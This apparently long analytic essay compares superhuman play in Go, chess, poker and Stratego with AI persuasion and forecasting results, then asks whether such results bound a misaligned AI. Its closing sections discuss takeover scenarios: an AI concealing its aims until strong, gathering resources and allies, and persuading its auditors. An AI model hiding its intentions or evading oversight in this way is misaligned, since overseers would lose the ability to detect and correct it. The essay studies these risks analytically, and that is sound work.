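Go scores games in points, which makes it possible to separate the two ways a stronger player can overcome a handicap. Black's final winning margin is

M = V − B + W,

where V is the margin Black would have with perfect play from the starting position, B is the total number of points Black loses through mistakes, and W is the total White loses. A negative M means that White wins. In Shin's last game, V was about 18.5 and M was 11.5, so his mistakes cost him about seven points more than KataGo's cost it.

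A program that plays more accurately reduces W, but W can't fall below zero. Once White plays perfectly, it can give a larger handicap only by finding ways to increase B. The same argument applies to chess, although a chess result doesn't record points so neatly.

Morse thinks KataGo is already close to the limit of the handicap that skill can overcome. He estimates that a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses would gain less than one stone (about 14 points) against it, and perhaps only seven or eight points. If Shin and KataGo are about even at two stones, such a player could give Shin roughly three. According to a contributor to *Code Name*, Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, made a similar estimate. He reportedly said that against God the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be quite sure of winning with three, and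 he would bet his life on four.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Morse bases his estimate on the narrow margins by which the top programs beat one another, but programs with the same blind spots may fail to punish each other's mistakes, as copies of Stockfish do. KataGo lost far more than 14 points when the loop attacks captured a large group. Go Seigen's remark was a guess, and Shin's three games are too few to establish that two stones is his true level.

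The estimate also leaves out B. A player who knows what people find difficult can increase B by choosing complicated positions, even if that means giving up some W. Leela's odds bots did this in chess, which is why they can give much larger odds than Stockfish could. How far B can grow depends mainly on the human, because someone who keeps the game simple and has hours to think makes fewer mistakes, whatever the opponent does.

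Chess also has a handicap that no skill can overcome, because a king alone can't give checkmate. The stronger player needs pieces to create problems for the opponent, and each piece it gives up leaves the opponent fewer ways to go wrong.

The sponsors of the Go match plan to repeat it every year. Morse says they may next enable KataGo's handicap mode and let it think during its opponent's turns, while keeping the handicap at two stones. If KataGo then wins easily, much of the improvement will probably have come from inducing more mistakes by its opponent.

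## Do the findings hold with hidden information, chance or open-ended rules?

Programs have also overtaken the best human players at poker, Stratego and other games with hidden information or chance, usually without solving them. People still win a noticeable share of these games, whereas they almost never beat a chess engine that starts with all its pieces. Outside games, AI systems now persuade people better than champion debaters do, and they forecast world events about as well as the best humans. Both results depend on conditions that board games don't have, such as whether people agree to talk to the AI and how predictable the events are.

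### Perfect play in poker

Poker players bet on cards that their opponents can't see. Someone who bets only with strong hands soon gives them away, so good play requires bluffing at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with a hand that can't lose or with a worthless one. An opponent who calls wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling gains 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = $0 on average, the same as folding. A player who bluffs less often wins less than they could against an opponent who always folds, and one who bluffs more often wins less than they could against an opponent who always calls.

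Perfect play in poker is therefore a set of probabilities rather than a list of best moves. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. When there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game value against any opponent, as a solution does in checkers. In poker, that value is an average amount of money, so a player can follow the strategy exactly and still lose for hours.

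In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and the number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) explains how they essentially solved the game, a result they first announced in 2015. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself and kept a running total of "regret" for every action at each decision point. Regret is the extra amount a player would have won by choosing differently (*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker*, 2024).

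Cepheus then chose each action in proportion to its total. If the totals were 0 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, it would call a quarter of the time and raise the rest of the time. The new algorithm, CFR+, never let a total fall below zero, so Cepheus could return to an action as soon as it proved useful, even if it had done badly for a long time. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, the strategy was very close to an equilibrium.

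Poker players measure stakes in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which means an opponent who knew its whole strategy could win only about one big blind every thousand hands on average. The calculation also showed that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand with perfect play.

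Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect the remaining error in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so even over that many hands, an average edge of up to about one thousandth of a big blind per hand could still be indistinguishable from luck.

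### Beating professionals before the solution

An earlier program from the same university, Polaris, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The 2008 version was still far from perfect. Its exploitability was 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand, almost a third of what a player would lose by folding every hand (750 thousandths).

Bowling and colleagues later played several old programs against Cepheus. They also calculated how much each program would lose to the best possible opponent. All the losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

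| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 23 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Cepheus, an almost perfect player, won only a small part of what each opponent's mistakes made available. Against Hyperborean 2011, a specialist opponent could win about 13 times as much as Cepheus did. The plain perfect player in nine men's morris had the same limitation. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but was much easier to exploit. As with KataGo, good results against ordinary opponents didn't rule out a large weakness.

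Cepheus did much better against people. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands. Bowling and colleagues kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilled. Cepheus won 87 thousandths per hand from the top fifth and 225 from the bottom fifth. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 from a weaker player. Some visitors may have been professionals, but the website recorded only usernames, so these results don't measure Cepheus's margin over the best humans.

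### How long an edge takes to outweigh luck

A skilled poker player can easily lose an evening's play to a beginner. If the better player wins w big blinds per hand on average, and a single hand typically varies by s, then after n hands the expected lead is w × n and luck typically moves the total by s × √n. The lead grows faster than the effect of luck, so skill eventually dominates. For a professional's edge of 0.05 big blinds, and the limit game's variation of 5, the figures are:

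| Hands | Expected lead (big blinds) | Typical effect of luck (big blinds) | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 158 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 84% |
| 27,000 | 1,350 | 822 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,581 | 99.9% |

At 200 hands an hour, 27,000 hands take 135 hours. Cepheus had an edge of 87 thousandths over its better visitors, which reaches the same 95% after about 9,000 hands. Doubling the edge quarters the number of hands needed, and doubling the variation quadruples it.

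### No-limit and six-player poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) puts the two-player version at more than 10^160 decision points, which is far too large for the method behind Cepheus. The programs DeepStack and Libratus nevertheless beat professionals by margins too large to be explained by luck.

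DeepStack calculates a strategy only for the part of the game it has reached and uses estimates for what comes later, much as a chess engine does. *DeepStack* (2017) includes a proof that the exploitability of this kind of method is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where d is the number of times the program recalculates its strategy, T is the number of rounds in each calculation, ε is the error in its estimates, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. Extra computation shrinks the first part towards zero. It does nothing for the second part, which falls only if the estimates improve. Chess engines have no comparable guarantee.

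Libratus played four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, reported that it won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Its total winnings were 17,640 big blinds, and luck would typically shift that total by only about 6,900, even if each hand varied four times as much as in the limit game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus often made "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which weren't part of top-level play at the time.

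Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Against five professionals at a time, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, or 480 big blinds in total. Luck would move such a total by at least 500 big blinds, so the raw score is weak evidence of skill. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of the luck, which reduced the standard error to about 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The win rate was then about 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that Pluribus was better but leaves the size of its edge uncertain.

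A solution would also guarantee much less with six players. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Two players can also make a third lose money even when the third has made no mistake. "Perfect play" has no agreed meaning in six-player poker, so Pluribus's dominance over professionals can't have depended on achieving it.

### Stratego and other games with hidden pieces

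In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights another. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. The methods used in poker programs require more computing as the amount of hidden information grows, so they don't work for Stratego. Human players stayed ahead even after a long industrial project with a budget of millions of dollars.

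*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to overtake them. One of its networks generates candidate moves and estimates who is winning, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program generates several plausible sets of hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each set and shifts towards the moves that do best. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

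The Stratego program Ataraxos won 15 games against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, drew four and lost one. That is a score of 85% and a lead of about 300 Elo, although with only 20 games the true lead could plausibly be from 170 to 600. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. His match therefore tests exploitability better than a short one would, but the attackers that beat KataGo trained on far more games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. A related program won all four of its 50-game series against three champions of Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

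The margins are smaller in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move in real time and see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, but the best humans won more than a quarter of their games against it.

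Hidden information could explain why people win these games more often than they beat Stockfish. A strong Stratego player has to vary their play unpredictably and take risks, so a weaker opponent sometimes guesses right. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top ones more often in Stratego than in chess.

Another explanation is that the programs are new. Ataraxos started out with a larger margin over its human champion than Deep Blue, which scored only 58% against Kasparov in 1997. Chess engines have had almost 30 years to improve since then. Hidden information clearly delayed superhuman play in Stratego, but it may limit the eventual margin less than today's scores suggest.

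### Diplomacy and alliances

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is strong play, but it falls well short of the result of Ataraxos, which beat the best player in the world.

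The league also didn't test how people would treat an opponent they knew to be a dangerous machine. If the six other players had identified Cicero and agreed to attack it first, even the best tactics probably wouldn't have saved it. But they would have had to keep that agreement while each could gain by breaking it.

Three people who divide $100 by majority vote face the same problem in its simplest form. Any two can agree to take $50 each and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees anyone any money. But a good negotiator might be in the winning pair almost every time. Alliances therefore reduce what a skilled player can guarantee, but not necessarily what that player can get in practice.

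Sokota and colleagues also tested their methods on games that involve cooperation. In Hanabi, all the players share one score, and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players cooperate against a third. The programs set new records in both, but their partners were programs of the same kind with the same goal. Diplomacy is harder because an ally may be planning a betrayal.

### Persuasion

A Diplomacy player has to persuade people as well as choose good moves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion directly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The table shows how far different groups of human persuaders moved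 opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This training cut the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 people tested was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

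The AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when it had to match their speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with an uncertainty of less than two points either way. The number of factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

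This resembles a chess match at time odds. The slower AI made about a third as many claims as the fast one and was 4.2 points less persuasive, so each doubling of claims corresponded to a gain of roughly 2.6 points. That pattern can't continue indefinitely, because people's reading speed is limited. The experiment also didn't test an AI that chose better arguments at human speed, so speed may not be the only possible source of an advantage.

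In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The sums were tiny, though, and people may be more careful with their savings than with a bonus they have just received.

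Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither showed an effect on a second donation decision several months later.

All of these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to change their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21.

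The covert version may have failed because it rarely had a chance to argue. The experiment shows that the ability to persuade someone in a conversation is worth much less if that conversation seldom happens, but not that hidden persuasion is weak when people hear a lot of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in experiments has not appeared in real politics. Such effects would be hard to detect if they were small or if campaigns kept their methods secret, but very large ones should be hard to hide.

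Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Auditors can't avoid the conversation, because they have to read what the system writes. None of the experiments tested trained auditors who expected deception.

### Forecasting world events

Some outcomes are hard to predict however capable the forecaster is. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster predicts q, the average score is

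p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can reduce the second part to zero by predicting the true probability, but nothing anyone does can reduce the first part. For an event with a 30% chance, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who predicts 40% averages 0.22.

Scores alone don't show how close a forecaster is to this limit, because nobody can observe the true probabilities. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model in an earlier comparison. A perfect forecaster would average about that score if every event had an 11% chance, but a mediocre forecaster could get the same score on easier questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) similarly argues that forecasting has no absolute scale, so people can only compare forecasters with one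 another.

By that measure, AI has nearly caught up with the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median prediction on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

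The human predictions in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this approach compares improving machines with a fixed human standard. Good Judgment has a reason to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem.

A competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus asks professional forecasters and bots the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

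If the bots keep improving, they may soon pull clearly ahead. But they may be approaching a limit that the professionals had nearly reached, in which case the gap would stay small. The market price is a practical yardstick because it combines the judgement of many people with money at stake. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price along with the question. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters on its list had reliably done better than copying that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

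But market prices aren't a proven ceiling. One company founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders have an obvious reason to mention such a success, while many less fortunate traders have no such reason to mention their results. The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with Dominus's result, because a trader can pick the few questions where the price looks wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer all of them.

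A small difference in score can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose the market gives an event a 40% chance and a better forecaster knows that the chance is 30%. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01 on average. But the better forecaster can bet against the event by paying 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of about 17%. Unpredictability limits a forecaster's accuracy, but the profit depends on how wrong the market is. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that unpredictability would limit an AI's advantage most in long-term planning.

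### Which differences from board games raise or lower the ceiling?

Chess and Go give both sides the same information, nearly equal starts and rules that neither can change. The evidence about what happens without these conditions varies a great deal in quality:

| Difference | Effect on the largest possible advantage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Lowers it in a single contest, but much less over many | Strong |
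| Unpredictable events | Lowers it by an unknown amount | Strong for the direction, weak for the size |
| Hidden information | Unclear | Several games, but no direct comparison |
| Many parties | Lowers what a player can guarantee and may raise what it can gain | Weak |
| Unequal starts | Raises or lowers it, depending on who is ahead | Strong in chess and Go, weak elsewhere |
| Changeable rules | Could move it either way | Almost none |

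Chance matters more when the stronger side has to win every contest than when it only has to win most of them. A player with a 60% chance of winning each contest has about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 contests, but only a 0.6% chance of winning all of ten contests. A poker player can lose thousands of hands and still finish ahead, whereas a plan that fails completely after one mistake has to succeed at every step.

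Hidden information gave neither side a built-in advantage in Stratego and poker, since both players had secrets of the same kind. Outside games, an AI system might know much more about its opponents than they know about it, or its developers might be able to read its messages and inspect its network while it learns little about them. The results from these games don't show how much either advantage would help.

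In the persuasion experiments, the debaters' head start in preparation didn't make up for the AI's writing speed. Chess odds games measure the effect of an unequal start much more cleanly, but results from games played without a rook are a poor guide to what an AI project would need against an opponent with a thousand times its money and people.

Situations where players can change the rules are the hardest to study with games, because a game stops being a useful measurement once a player can rewrite it. In one small example from the persuasion experiments, the researchers could limit the AI's writing speed because they controlled the platform, but an opponent with that control could have removed the limit.

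## Can these results put a bound on what a misaligned AI could do?

Game results can't put a useful bound on what a misaligned AI could do. People have drawn four limits from them: perfect play caps any advantage, extra computation helps less and less, a large enough lead in resources beats any skill, and a defender can hold out without matching the attacker. Each holds in some games, but applying it outside games requires a further premise about the world that no game can test. The best-known argument that people would certainly lose also depends on such a premise.

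### Predicting the winner without the moves

According to titotal, Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster. Miles saw no point in working out the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that people would have to play as well as Stockfish 17 to predict its moves, but can easily predict that it will beat them. They likewise expect a smarter AI's actions to be harder to predict and its success to be easier to predict.

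Miles's argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an AI takeover because nobody can describe a convincing plan for one. The commentators on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol couldn't have described its 37th move in advance either. But people can predict that Stockfish will win because they have seen it win many games from the same starting position. If it starts without its queen, they need new evidence. titotal points out that, by Miles's reasoning, Stockfish should just as obviously win without its queen, yet it lost nine out of ten games that way.

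Nobody has a comparable record of contests between a superintelligent AI and humanity. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues more broadly that the world isn't a giant chess game.

### Does perfect play cap the advantage?

The argument from perfect play has two premises:

1. In a game like chess, every position has a value, and no player can force a better result than that.
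2. A contest between an AI and humanity is a game of this kind.

It concludes that there is a limit to what an AI could gain, however capable it became.

The first premise is true, but the cap applies only to what a player can force against perfect replies. An opponent who makes mistakes can lose from a drawn position. If chess is a draw, Stockfish can't force a win from the start, but it still beats every human. The cap protects people only in domains where they already play almost perfectly, as adults do at noughts and crosses.

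Even a correct estimate of the ceiling in chess would be little comfort. Kenneth Regan has estimated that perfect play would have a rating of 3600, which is 718 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the Elo formula gives a perfect player an expected score of about 0.98 against Carlsen at his peak.

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), Yudkowsky makes fun of people who assume they are near the top. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has learned all the important lessons of the game and so is in its "top tier". He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master, which would require a rating of about 2330. After losing, he suggests they form a team to make up for each other's weaknesses. The master tells him that the possibilities of chess are endless but "not as wide as the Earth", and that in such a small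 domain one player can simply be better than another.

The story is a parody and doesn't show how far people are from the ceiling in anything. But weak players can't easily see how much better it is possible to play, as the story describes. The world has far more options than a chessboard, so there may be more room above human ability, though more options don't guarantee more room. The variant of Go in which the first player to place 181 stones wins, for example, has far more positions than chess and leaves no room for skill.

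The second premise is also doubtful. Chess has fixed rules, two players and an agreed end, but nobody has written down the possible moves in a conflict with an AI. There is surely a physical limit on what any agent can do, but it rules out very little unless we can estimate where it lies.

### Limits that nobody had proved

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten used Regan's estimate to forecast that chess engines' progress would probably level off within a few years, because they were approaching perfect play. Stockfish was rated around 3400 at the time, AlphaZero perhaps 3500, and the best ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year.

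Whether this has happened depends on the openings. Ratings from balanced openings have risen little in recent years, but the newest Stockfish still wins far more game pairs than it loses against the previous version. Felten's estimate of the ceiling was reasonable, but it was extrapolated, not proven.

Two much better-supported limits in computer science turned out to be wrong in late 2026. One concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For decades the fastest known method took about n log n steps for n data points, and experts widely believed no method could be faster. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

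The following month, OpenAI proved the minimum number of operations for programs that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For n data points, the minimum is about n times the square root of log n, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For a million data points, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum is therefore about 4.5 million operations, not the 20 million experts had believed.

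The other limit was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with n. Many researchers had assumed this to show that other problems were also hard.

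OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said an internal model had found the core of the algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

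Neither result implies that an AI would be all-powerful. An algorithm that is faster on enormous inputs may be slower at every practical size, and new algorithms can help defenders as well as attackers. But anyone who had relied on either belief to set a bound on what an AI could compute would have been wrong, even though experts had failed for decades to find a better method. The estimates of perfect play in chess have far less support than those beliefs had.

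Even a proved limit applies only to the methods the proof covers. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of sorting a list of numbers. A program that can only compare the numbers with each other needs about n log n steps, but one that uses their digits can often sort them in about n.

### Do the returns to computation diminish?

Felten also argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively. The reasoning, from an earlier post in the Princeton CITP series, runs as follows:

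1. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years.
2. Chess ratings rose only in a straight line.
3. Designing better AI systems may have similarly diminishing returns.

If so, a more intelligent AI would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten's example is an AI whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad likewise argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on insufficiently supported growth assumptions.

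The second premise depends on the choice of scale. A straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in the odds of winning. Felten defended Elo as the natural measure because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the United States federation's skill classes each span 200 points. A reader objected that results only put players in order, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

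Steady growth can also produce a huge gap. An engine that starts level with the world champion and gains 50 points a year is 1,000 points ahead after 20 years, with an expected score of about 0.997. Diminishing returns may therefore give people more time to react, but they don't limit how far ahead an AI could eventually get.

Gwern examines the related argument that many important problems become much harder as they grow, so a better AI can solve only slightly larger ones for slightly larger rewards, and the long-term consequences stay small.

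Gwern objects to the first step because agents rarely need exact answers. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, but for a map of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest. Game programmers made the same compromise when they gave up perfect play.

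The last step fails when small advantages accumulate. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo was rated 3358, which gives it an expected score of 0.94 against Carlsen at his peak. If there were no draws, it would win about 94% of games but 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also points out that the human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet.

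These examples show that diminishing returns are compatible with an overwhelming advantage, but they don't show that an AI would get one. An advantage also compounds only if the contests repeat and the agent can survive losing some of them.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that returns might diminish most in the kind of planning that a takeover would need. It distinguishes short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term ones, such as leading a company for a decade. People can check the result of a short-term task on its own merits, but they can't judge a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

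Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many short-term tasks, but they think the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term plans to be worthwhile. Advanced weather models, for instance, are much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but they lose their advantage as the forecast gets longer, until no amount of skill does better than a simple rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above it. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

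Their other main point is that an AI with long-term goals would face people who, unlike people today, had powerful short-term AI tools to write software, find security flaws and monitor other systems. A takeover would therefore require long-term AI to be much more useful than people with such tools, and they doubt that it would be.

Critics reply that the test scores don't show that intelligence stops helping, because companies also select for charisma, persistence and luck, which pulls down the average score even if intelligence is useful at every level. They add that the scores come from a narrow range of human ability. One critic guessed that the head of a large company could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, and that an AI could absorb millions of times as much of the company's data.

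Another critic argued that wealth and technology are unlike the weather because they can keep growing for a very long time, so a plan to accumulate them can work even if nobody can predict the details. Barak answered that simple rules usually already capture the predictable part of the future.

An AI might not need elaborate long-term plans. It could pursue a distant goal through a series of short-term tasks that it did clearly better than people, such as breaking into computer systems. And if people relied on AI tools for every analysis and recommendation, the tools might in effect be making the long-term decisions.

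Later evidence is mixed. AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, which is consistent with a limit on prediction. But Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about "social manipulation", which they compared to persuading a dog to give up a bone. AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations. Their argument is strongest for a plan that depends on predicting many people's choices years ahead. It gives much less reason to expect a limit on an AI that can act quickly and adjust as it goes.

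### Can enough resources beat any skill?

titotal used the results against Stockfish to argue that humanity might defeat a much more intelligent AI. The argument needs three premises:

1. For any gap in skill, some difference in resources is large enough to reverse the result.
2. Humanity would start with at least that large a lead over a misaligned AI.
3. People would discover the threat while they still had the lead.

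The first premise is true in chess, since a lone king can't win. But people have been bad at estimating how large the difference must be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On these figures, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it.

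Leela's queen-odds bot later proved far stronger than that. Kaufman estimated that a player would need a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with it. The rating scale and the fast games explain part of the difference. A strong grandmaster should still win, but the calculation was wrong by hundreds of points, largely because it assumed an engine that hadn't learned to play without a queen.

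Nobody knows what advantage in a conflict with an AI would correspond to an extra queen in chess. titotal thinks humanity would need far more than 30% more people, because human generals have often won when heavily outnumbered. But if people caught a misaligned AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity and servers.

Resources can also change hands. A chess engine that starts without its queen never gets it back, but an AI might earn money, take over computers or recruit human allies. titotal concedes that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. Humans might therefore lose a lead that would have been decisive on the first day before they use it.

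The weakest premise is that people would discover a misaligned AI. Commenters replied to titotal that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was still weak, and that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. Chess players both know when the game has begun, but an AI that hid its intentions could choose when to start, and might wait until its handicap was small.

Hiding only helps an AI that is good at it. If systems become dangerous gradually, developers may catch less capable ones first and learn what to look for. An AI that must appear harmless also can't openly gather resources. The outcome depends on whether AI systems learn to conceal their aims before or after they become a serious threat, and we can't learn which comes first from games with a visible board.

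### Can a defender hold without matching the attacker?

Drawn chess games suggest that a defender doesn't have to be as good as the attacker. This argument also has three premises:

1. The defender starts in a position it can hold.
2. Its mistakes stay small enough not to lose that position.
3. Holding the position counts as success.

The third premise is the most attractive one for humanity, which already controls the world and needs only the equivalent of a draw in chess to keep that control. But humanity would have to avoid defeat every time, and a defender with a 99% chance of surviving each contest has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent ones.

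The first two premises are harder to defend. Hex and Go have no draws, so a defender who starts in a losing position loses unless the attacker makes a mistake. KataGo seemed secure against every human for years, until an opponent studied it and found a weakness that ordinary play had never exposed.

Attackers outside games can also avoid the strongest part of a defence. Gwern notes that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed how often the US National Security Agency got around encryption without breaking the mathematics. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to add hardware bugs, tapped private cables between data centres and used legal orders to obtain keys. A chess engine can't get around its opponent's play in this way, so chess results don't measure how well people would defend against such methods.

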